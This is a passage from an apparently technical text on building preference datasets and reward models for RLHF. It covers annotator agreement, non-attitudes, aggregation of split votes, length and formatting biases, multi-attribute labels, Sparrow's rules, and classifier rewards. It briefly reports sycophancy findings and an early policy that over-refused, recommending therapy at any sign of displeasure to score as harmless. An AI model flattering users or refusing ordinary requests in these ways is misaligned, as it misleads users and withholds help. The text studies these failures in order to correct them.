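Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each annotator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

At 73% agreement, each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

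$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.93.$$

At 63% agreement, the same calculation gives 75% for one annotator and 85% for a majority of three. At 77%, it gives 87% and 95%.

Using the majority of three labels instead of a single label raises accuracy from 84% to 93% but triples the cost, which is a poor use of money under these assumptions. If either completion is equally likely to be better, a label that is right 84% of the time provides 0.36 bits of information about which one is, and a majority that is right 93% of the time provides 0.64 bits. For the same money, single labels on three different pairs provide 1.09 bits in total. A developer who believes that errors are random should label more pairs once each and rely on reward model training to average out the mistakes.

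However, the same formula fits annotators who never make a mistake. If 84% of people prefer the first completion and 16% prefer the second, two random annotators will agree 73% of the time, and a majority of three will side with the larger group 93% of the time. In this case, majority voting makes the minority's preference appear less often in the labels without making them more accurate.

Average agreement is also 73% if everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and opinion is evenly split on the rest. Adding annotators, however many, won't bring the majority any closer to a right answer on the evenly split pairs.

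Annotators can also make the same mistake. If they all skim the text and pick the longer answer, they agree every time, and the formula wrongly puts their accuracy at 100%.

### Why people disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators chose different completions and at least one felt strongly about it. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair. The most common were:

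| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described its strengths as a server, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request, and better training for annotators wouldn't settle which one the user meant.

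Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. With 50 pairs per dataset, the larger percentages have a standard error of about 7 points. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves, so they may have mistaken some carelessness for taste. But even if several percentages are well off, random mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

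### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Differences in taste can explain disagreement between annotators only if each annotator has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often don't have one.

Decades of survey research help explain why annotators' answers can be unreliable. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they may choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. People can also interpret the same question differently.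 One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting.

If a label records a non-attitude, no aggregation method can recover a preference from it. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether labels are stable before deciding how to aggregate them. They accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse answers pass this test, and worry mainly about ambiguous questions and questions of value.

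Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores of up to 100. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases where someone had scored the same prompt and completion more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. But they chose between the two labels partly by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, so the split depends as much on which exchanges happened to recur as on the annotators.

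In PluriHarms, annotators scored how harmful prompts were. When the same annotator scored two prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average, and that removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency therefore can't be assumed to average out. The consistent annotators weren't necessarily right, though, since a person who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

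They also answer the objection that the annotators weren't paying attention, pointing out that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. A more serious limitation is that both datasets contain scores instead of choices. Someone who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still prefer that answer to the same alternative on both days.

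A developer can estimate how many choices are random by showing some pairs to the same annotator twice, with the completions in the opposite order the second time. Someone who chooses at random will pick the same completion again half the time. If annotators repeat 90% of their choices, and real preferences never change, then about 20% of the choices were random.

### What to do with a split vote

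Suppose that three of five annotators prefer completion A and two prefer B. The developer can handle this pair in several ways:

| Treatment | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Training favours A as if all five had chosen it |
| Discard the pair | None |
| Soft label of 0.6 | Training moves the reward difference towards 0.41 |
| Predict a spread | Training can fit a small average difference and wide disagreement |

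Majority vote is simple, and it works well if dissenting labels are mistakes. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that it also throws away good answers. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged whether answers were acceptable, with three people rating three answers to each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer.

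That figure is weaker evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each participant had accepted each answer independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved answer. The result does show that picking a single winner can make an acceptable answer look bad.

Discarding pairs that annotators disagree on avoids treating disputed labels as certain, but it also leaves the reward model with no evidence about contested questions. The reward model will still score the policy's answers to those questions.

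Soft labels preserve the split in annotators' votes, but five annotators are too few to estimate the population's split precisely. If 60% of the population prefers A, the share among five random annotators has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models with each annotator's label as a separate example, which amounts to using soft labels. These models correctly predicted 64.8% of individual choices on MultiPref and 67.8% on HelpSteer2, slightly less than the 66.3% and 68.3% for models trained on majority labels.

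Even with soft labels, a Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish a split vote from two answers that nobody can tell apart, because it represents both with a small reward difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each completion's reward. They treat a reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 in either direction as a strong preference.

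Suppose two completions have equal mean rewards, but the difference between their rewards varies from person to person. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts a tie 68% of the time and a strong preference 0.3% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts a tie 20% of the time and a strong preference 45% of the time, split equally between the two completions.

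To test whether models could find disputed pairs, the researchers measured how often each model ranked a disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one. Guessing would give 50%. Bradley-Terry models scored 44% to 49% when the researchers took a small reward difference as a sign of dispute. The models that predict a variance reached 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, and they predicted individual choices as accurately as Bradley-Terry models did. They would still miss many disputes.

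Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that ordinary choices can't determine the spread. If the rewards have means $r_1$ and $r_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the chance that the first completion wins is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Doubling all four numbers leaves the result unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs for ties and strong preferences help to fix the scale, because doubling the numbers would make ties rarer.

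Fang and colleagues fix this by adding two yes-or-no labels for single completions, which record whether each one clears a low and a high quality standard. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 1. If a completion clears the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one half the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If it clears the lower one only 69% of the time and the higher one still half the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2. Because the standards are the same for every prompt, these labels also remove the prompt-only shift.

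The researchers report better reward models and policies on four datasets. But they generated the extra labels automatically, by applying cut-offs to scores from existing reward models or a language-model judge. The extra labels therefore don't record disagreement between people, which the predicted spread is supposed to represent.

For a divisive prompt, it may be better to set a policy than to count votes. Zhang and colleagues used a related model to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public test set. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the request was ambiguous. A developer can write rules for such cases, for example that the model should ask what the user meant when a request is ambiguous.

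### Biases that annotators share

Biases that most annotators share are harder to notice because they don't cause disagreement. They can also grow during training. If people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, a reward model that learns this preference gives the flattering answer a bonus of about 0.25. If the reference policy is equally likely to write either answer, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ will write the flattering one $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as often as the other.

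Length is one such bias. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for it, the rate at which people preferred their models' summaries to human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points. People still preferred the summaries of their 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. The researchers had already tried to limit the problem by using only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, annotators should ignore length unless the answers are otherwise tied, and then slightly prefer the shorter one. Developers can also balance lengths after labelling, as Wen and colleagues did.

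Formatting contributed to 20% of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues examined in MultiPref and 32% of those in HelpSteer2. People clearly react to headings and lists, though these figures don't show whether most prefer them. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, a minor difference in formatting justifies a rating of only "slightly better". If the user asked for a table and got a list, annotators treat it as a failure to follow instructions, which counts for more.

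Sycophancy, or agreement with the user's views, is harder to remove because a pleasant answer may seem better to the person judging it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024), which Lambert cites, reports that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines work against this by telling annotators to favour an answer that points out a false premise in the question. Lambert also mentions the option of having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, so that nobody judges replies to their own opinions. Long conversations are difficult to collect this way, because someone has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

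Lambert also warns of prefix bias, in which the beginning of a completion influences the choice too much, but gives no estimate of its size. A developer could measure it by swapping the opening sentences of two completions, showing them to other annotators and counting how often the preference follows the opening. Asking annotators to justify a rating for each completion before they choose, as Wang and colleagues did, should help by giving them a reason to read to the end. If completions with certain openings are still chosen too often, the developer can rebalance the data so that each opening appears equally often in chosen and rejected completions.

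## Collecting comparisons for many attributes

Accuracy, politeness, length and toxicity are attributes, meaning properties of a completion that people can judge separately. Developers usually care about several at once. They may want answers that are more accurate without being longer, or just as friendly but less flattering. If people only choose which of two completions is better overall, developers can't tell which attribute decided the choice.

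### Why overall choices can't separate attributes

Suppose that in every pair the more accurate completion is also 100 words longer, and annotators choose it 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is then 1. If accuracy contributes $w_a$ to that difference and length contributes $w_l$, the labels tell us only that

$$w_a + w_l = 1.$$

If the more accurate completion is always 100 words longer, annotators who care only about accuracy would produce the same data as annotators who care only about length, and another million such pairs wouldn't help distinguish them. Telling them apart requires pairs in which the more accurate completion is 100 words shorter. That completion should win 73% of the time if annotators care only about accuracy and 27% of the time if they care only about length.

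Real attributes are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still increases the number of comparisons needed. If the differences in accuracy and length have correlation $\rho$, a developer needs about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many closely matched pairs to estimate each weight with the same precision as it would if they were uncorrelated. That is 5.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99.

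*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem, so a fixed penalty per word is too simple a correction for this preference.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a reward model's mistake in comparing two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the writer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but says that there are 270 electors, when there are 538. The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suspect that it made this mistake because people had written both answers, while its training data contained only text from language models. Confounded attributes could also explain the mistake, since a detailed answer was probably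 better than an admission of ignorance in most of the training pairs.

### One question for each attribute

A developer can ask annotators to compare the completions in each pair on each attribute. With ten attributes, 10,000 pairs require 100,000 judgements, or 300,000 if three annotators answer each question. Having one person read a pair and answer all ten questions takes less time than splitting the questions among ten people. If reading a pair takes four minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, one person needs nine minutes per pair, while ten people need 45 minutes in total.

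But one person's ten answers may mostly repeat a single impression. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a later definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". An annotator who likes a completion may mark it as more accurate and more polite without checking either. Accuracy and politeness then look correlated even if they are unrelated in the completions.

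Asking annotators about attributes can also change their overall judgements. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, one group of annotators checked answers for a list of errors and scored their overall quality, while another group gave only the overall score. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with every error on the list. A developer who adds a question about formatting may therefore get overall choices that depend more on formatting.

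When language models act as annotators, their scores for different attributes can be much more strongly correlated than people's scores. According to *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), when GPT-4 scored several attributes of a summary in one output, its scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people's scores. Some correlation is reasonable, because good summaries tend to be good in several ways, but at 0.979 one score predicts 96% of the variance in another, so the second score adds very little information.

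Asking each person only a few questions is a compromise. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues had people check conversations against a list of rules and limited each person to five rules per conversation to prevent fatigue. This limit should also reduce the halo effect.

### The cost of a rare attribute

For some attributes most comparisons are wasted. Suppose that 2% of completions contain an insult. The chance that exactly one of two random completions contains an insult is

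$$2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 3.9\%.$$

In 96% of pairs, neither completion contains an insult, so an annotator asked which is more insulting has no basis for choosing. To get 500 pairs in which at least one completion contains an insult, the developer needs to collect about 12,800 comparisons.

| Completions with the attribute | Pairs where exactly one has it | Comparisons for 500 such pairs |
|---|---|---|
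| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 18% | 2,800 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 12,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 250,000 |

This applies to attributes that a completion either has or lacks. Two answers nearly always differ at least slightly in politeness or clarity.

Careless labels do more damage when the attribute is rare. If annotators catch every insult but also report a difference in 2% of the pairs without insults, the 12,800 comparisons produce about 250 false reports alongside the 500 true ones, so one in three reported differences is false. If annotators can't answer "neither", every pair without insults gets a meaningless label.

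The calculation also treats the two completions as independent, even though they share a prompt. Suppose all the insults come from 4% of prompts, and half the completions of those prompts contain one. Insults still appear in 2% of completions overall, but only 2% of pairs are informative, so the developer needs 25,000 comparisons. A developer who can find those prompts in advance needs only 1,000.

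### Making the attribute more common

In adversarial prompting, people try to write prompts that bring out the attribute. Glaese and colleagues tested how much a specific target helps them. They collected 1,078 conversations with a language model, asking about half the participants to make it break one particular rule and the rest to make it say anything harmful, and had other people judge the results. Participants given a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than those given the general task. The difference was especially large for the rule against financial advice, which people with the general task seldom tried to break, even though their instructions listed it.

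Prompts written this way differ from ordinary ones. If every insult in the data follows a provocation, the reward model gets little training on insults in friendly conversations. A policy trained on the same data may also learn to respond warily to any prompt that resembles an attack.

Developers can also instruct a language model to show the attribute, such as by asking for one rude answer and one polite answer to the same question. This takes little effort, but the rude answers may be caricatures. A reward model trained on them could detect shouting and name-calling but miss condescension. The developer also has to remove the instruction before annotators see the pair, because the rude answer is the one that follows a prompt asking for rudeness.

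Editing one completion gives the cleanest comparison. For example, a developer can add an insult to an ordinary answer and pair the new version with the original. The rest of the text is identical, so the label can't reflect differences in accuracy, and length changes only slightly. But the reward model may learn to detect the edit itself, because inserted sentences can interrupt the text or make it consistently longer. RightDiff's developers removed a similar clue when they deleted giveaway comments from deliberately buggy programs. Making harmless edits to the other completion too would weaken the clue.

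Finally, people can write examples themselves. In *NANO* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), people rate single sentences from a language model for how well they match a topic or preference, and can add up to five of their own when good examples are rare. The ratings train both the language model and a critic, a network that guides the model's output much as a reward model might. The improved model then generates the next batch.

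OPT-1.3B, one of the models tested, wrote about military topics only 2% of the time without training. At that rate, a batch of eight sentences would contain no military sentence 85% of the time, so a few examples written by annotators can help a lot at the start. With a smaller model, GPT-2, annotators labelled 128 sentences per round and added five of their own for the military and space topics. After two or three rounds, 99.2% of GPT-2's sentences were on topic for each.

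Later rounds help because the model writes more sentences with the attribute, so annotators see more examples of it. In a separate test with 82 labels, Fan and colleagues reached 99% accuracy on the military topic with several rounds and 77% with a single round. For an unwanted attribute such as toxicity, a developer would have to train a separate copy of the model to produce the attribute and use that copy only to generate data.

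Written examples may also teach the reward model to recognise human prose instead of the attribute, particularly if all the positive examples come from people and all the negative ones from a model. Five sentences cover only a few of the ways an attribute can appear.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues split the overall judgement into helpfulness and harmlessness and collected a separate dataset for each. For helpfulness, annotators asked the model for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

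The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later rounds, with better models, added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness.

A reward model trained on only one of the datasets did much worse than chance on the other, whereas accuracy would be near 50% if the two attributes were unrelated. This is probably because a reply such as "I can't answer that" usually wins a harmlessness comparison and loses a helpfulness comparison. Reward models trained on both datasets did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the reply accordingly.

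Because annotators were asked to choose the more harmful reply, each conversation continued from the worse one. A developer can reverse the labels for training, but the data still contained few examples, after the first turn, of how to handle a harmful request well. In an early version of the project, policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. A policy could get a high harmlessness score simply by declining, while improving helpfulness was harder.

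The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training. They also advised other developers to ask annotators for the best reply instead of the worst, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful or talk the user out of it. But when they had earlier asked annotators to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful reply, some found the task confusing and made mistakes. *Constitutional AI* (2022) later trained its initial assistants on human labels for helpfulness only, and had a language model judge harmlessness using written principles.

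### From two attributes to 23 rules

"Harmless" still covers many attributes. For Sparrow, a dialogue system from DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In one task, annotators chose the best of several replies, which gave their overall preference. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether it had. The rule labels therefore applied to single conversations rather than to comparisons between replies.

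Narrower questions produced more consistent answers. Two people judged each conversation both on specific rules and on a general rule against harmful statements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on the general rule. Specific rules probably left annotators with fewer decisions about what "harmful" means.

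The rules also made the data go further. Instead of training 23 separate networks, Glaese and colleagues trained one that reads a rule together with a conversation and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke it. They compared it with a classifier that only learned whether a conversation was unsafe. The measure was how often each one ranked a random rule-breaking conversation as riskier than a random compliant one:

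| Training data | Reads the rule | General safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 77% |
| Half | 81% | 69% |

The network that takes the rule as input did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. The full set had only 538 conversations, including those held back for testing, so this advantage might shrink with more data.

When people tried to make the finished Sparrow system break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. But training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. One possible cause is that the team collected less data for all these rules to protect annotators from distressing material. Another is that Sparrow found convincing web pages to support medical claims and even stereotypes.

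A list of rules also misses whatever its writers didn't think of. At least 19 of 566 conversations in which people looked for any kind of harm contained harms that the specific rules didn't cover. Glaese and colleagues therefore think a general rule could be useful for finding new specific ones.

### Locating errors and naming criteria

A completion can be accurate in one sentence and wrong in the next. Fan and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often stayed on the requested topic for only part of a 50-token passage, although their labels applied to the whole passage. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues that annotators struggle to reliably compare answers that contain a mixture of faults, and that recording the type and location of errors helps.

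*Fine-Grained Human Feedback* collects different types of feedback for different kinds of error. This makes sense because an annotator can mark a sentence that contains an invented fact, but has to judge the whole answer to notice that a fact is missing. Comparing the answer with a more complete one may make the omission obvious.

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, attach a written criterion to each comparison. Each record contains a prompt, two completions, a criterion and the completion that wins under that criterion. The reward becomes $r(c,x,y)$, where $c$ is the criterion, and training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The same pair can appear twice with different winners under different criteria, for example if one answer is more concise and the other more detailed, so a reward model must use the criterion to fit both labels.

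Their test set has 3,725 pairs, covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. They discarded 23% of the instances because the criterion was invalid. Another 15% were discarded because the students' preferences conflicted, so people can disagree even when the criterion is explicit.

Jin and colleagues trained their reward model on 69,000 pairs with criteria written by GPT-4o. For each existing pair, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that would favour one of the completions, and other models then checked the label. This is much cheaper than asking people about every attribute, but a criterion written to fit a particular winner may describe it so closely that the reward model only has to match words. The trained model chose the right completion in 73.7% of the human-labelled pairs without ties, which is useful evidence that it learned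 more than GPT-4o's phrasing.

Comparing completions on separate criteria doesn't remove the shift in scores that depends only on the prompt. This shift can differ between criteria, so a politeness score of 3 and an accuracy score of 2 don't show that an answer is more polite than accurate.

### When every completion expresses the same values

Asking annotators better questions can't help if the completions don't differ in the attribute. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators can't express a preference for a religious one.

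The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers the team had written or selected to reflect different values. These values lay on two scales, one from tradition and religion to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same everyday prompts in English, almost all their scores fell towards reason and autonomy. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within that range.

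On average, only 15% of sets of four independently sampled answers contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one that emphasised security. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, so this is another rare attribute. Raising the sampling temperature didn't reliably help, since answers worded differently can still express the same values.

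The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to be included. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a single model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", without naming the values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%.

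The researchers then tested whether a policy could learn each value from such data. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the answer that better matched a chosen value, and they trained policies on these labels. Policies trained on independently sampled answers, even from 21 different models, beat the original model about as often as chance. Policies trained on negatively correlated answers from one model won about 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that varied completions make a preference easier to learn, but people might judge the final policies differently, because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the policies.

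The team used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first turn of each conversation, the model wrote three of the four answers together, and the fourth was its ordinary answer. Including the ordinary answer gives annotators an alternative when the other three seem contrived. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, and these explanations can help separate attributes that tend to occur together.

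### Combining the scores

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both need a single number for each completion. If a developer has a score $r_k$ for each attribute, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

The weights mean little unless the scores have comparable scales. If preference scores typically vary by 3 points and the estimated probability of following a rule varies by 0.1, equal weights give preference 30 times as much influence. For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues normalised the preference and rule scores by their running averages and standard deviations before adding them. Training only on the preference score made policies much more popular with annotators but also made them break more rules. Adding the rule score reduced violations, and annotators still clearly preferred the resulting policies to the original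 model.

A sum also lets a high score on one attribute make up for a failure on another. Sparrow's rule score was the average over all rules, so with 23 rules, certainly breaking one lowers it by only 0.043. To choose among several replies from the finished system, Glaese and colleagues used a stricter formula:

$$R = \sigma(s)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $s$ is how far the preference score lies above its average on a validation set, and $q_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. If any $q_i$ is zero, the whole score is zero. But if one $q_i$ is 0.01 and the other 22 are 1, the rule factor is still 0.82.

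The table shows two replies to the same prompt, one of which almost certainly breaks a rule. The last column adds a prompt-only shift of 3 to both preference scores:

| Reply | $s$ | Rule factor | Combined score | Combined score after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks one rule | 2 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Follows every rule | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The rule-breaking reply ranks higher before the shift and lower after it, even though the difference between the preference scores hasn't changed. A weighted sum would keep the same ranking, but this formula is nonlinear in the scores. Sparrow's training probably limited the problem. When annotators marked every reply in a comparison as poor, training pushed all of those preference scores below zero, which helped anchor the scale.

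Some good compromises can't get the highest total under any fixed weights. Suppose a fully compliant answer to a risky request scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 0 and 10, and a careful partial answer scores 4.5 on both. With equal weights of one half, the totals are 5, 5 and 4.5. Shifting weight towards either attribute raises one of the extremes above 5 and leaves the partial answer at 4.5. A developer who ranks answers by the lower of their two scores would choose the partial answer.

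The right weights can also depend on the prompt. Extra detail improves a tutorial but not the answer to a yes-or-no question, and whether refusing is good depends on the request, so a single weight for either attribute will be wrong for some prompts. A developer could learn the weights from overall choices, perhaps separately for each kind of prompt, but would then need pairs in which the attributes vary independently.

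Bai and colleagues combined attributes earlier, by training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and multiplying the harmlessness loss by a constant. Raising the constant from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Larger models may be better at distinguishing prompts that call for helpfulness from those that call for harmlessness, which would make their accuracy less sensitive to the constant.

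If nothing else should outweigh an attribute, a developer can set a minimum for it instead of a weight. For example, the developer could discard every reply with more than a 5% chance of breaking a rule, then choose the most preferred of the rest. This would reject the rule-breaking reply in the table however high its preference score. The cut-off needs an absolute scale, which Sparrow's rule scores had because annotators judged each conversation on its own.

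## Yes-or-no labels and attribute classifiers

An annotator can tell whether an answer contains an insult without comparing it to another answer. Yes-or-no labels on single completions suit narrow attributes like this, and a developer can train an attribute classifier on them and use its output as a reward, as with Sparrow's rule network.

### From labels to a reward

1. Annotators read single completions and label each one $z = 1$ if it has the attribute and $z = 0$ if it doesn't.
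2. The developer trains a network that reads the prompt and completion and returns one number, the logit $f(x,y)$. The estimated probability that the completion has the attribute is $q = \sigma(f)$. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, $-z \log q - (1-z) \log(1-q)$.
3. Policy training uses either $\log q$ or the logit as the reward. For an unwanted attribute such as toxicity, $1-q$ takes the place of $q$.

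If the classifier gives a completion an 80% chance of being polite, the loss is 0.22 when the annotator says it is polite and 1.61 when the annotator says it isn't. The Bradley-Terry model would give the same losses for comparing the completion with one whose reward is zero. Because this zero reference is the same for every prompt, the labels determine the zero point of the reward, and no freedom remains to shift all of a prompt's rewards by the same amount. A developer can therefore use one threshold for all prompts, such as a 95% chance of being polite.

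The log-probability and the logit rank completions identically, so best-of-n sampling gives the same result with either. They differ in how much they reward near-certainty:

| Estimated probability | Log-probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 99% | −0.01 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | 6.91 |

Raising the classifier's probability from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the log-probability but adds 2.3 to the logit. A policy trained on the logit is therefore still rewarded for making the classifier more confident, even after the completion clearly has the attribute.

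Yes-or-no labels don't make a rare attribute any easier to find. If 2% of completions contain an insult, annotators have to read 25,000 completions to find 500 insults, about as many completions as in the 12,800 pairs calculated earlier. The labels save work by letting developers use text that has no partner. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, point out that pairs with a shared prefix don't exist for most of the attributes a developer might want to control. They trained their toxicity classifier on a public collection of 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. The classifier can be less accurate on a language model's completions, which may differ from people's comments.

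### What the best policy does with a classifier reward

Let $a$ stand for "the completion has the attribute", and suppose the classifier's probability $P(a \mid x,y)$ is correct. With the log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1$, the exponential in the formula for the best policy cancels the logarithm:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, P(a \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x,y)}{P(a \mid x)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, a).$$

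The sum in the denominator is the chance that a completion from the reference policy has the attribute, and the last step uses Bayes' rule. The best policy is therefore the reference policy conditioned on the attribute. Sampling from it is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy and discarding every completion without the attribute.

A developer could get the same distribution without training the policy by drawing a completion, keeping it with probability $P(a \mid x,y)$, and otherwise trying again. For an attribute found in 2% of completions, this takes 50 attempts per answer on average, whereas policy training does the extra computation once, in advance.

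Conditioning can change the policy less than one might expect. Suppose the reference policy writes a blunt answer 80% of the time and a warm one 20% of the time, and annotators call the blunt one polite in 30% of cases and the warm one in 90%. Multiplying each answer's probability by its rate of "polite" labels gives 0.24 for the blunt answer and 0.18 for the warm one. The best policy therefore still writes the blunt answer 57% of the time, because a single annotator's "polite" label is too weak as evidence to outweigh the reference policy's strong preference for bluntness.

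For other values of $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference probability by $P(a \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so this factor is the chance that ten independent annotators would all call the answer polite. The policy then writes the warm answer more than 99.9% of the time.

Using the logit as the reward with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the reference probability by the odds, $q/(1-q)$. The warm answer's share becomes 84% instead of 43%. The policy no longer follows the conditional distribution, and an answer scored 99.9% gets ten times the weight of one scored 99%. Developers may want the stronger push, but they could get one by lowering $\beta$ instead of using the logit, without favouring the completions the classifier is most confident about.

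All of this assumes that the classifier is right. If it confuses politeness with exclamation marks, the best policy conditions on exclamation marks.

### Sentiment, toxicity and rewards for single tokens

Ziegler and colleagues used such a classifier in the experiment where they knew the true reward. They trained it on Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative, and used its logit for "positive" as the true reward of a continuation. The policy then learned to continue book excerpts in a positive tone.

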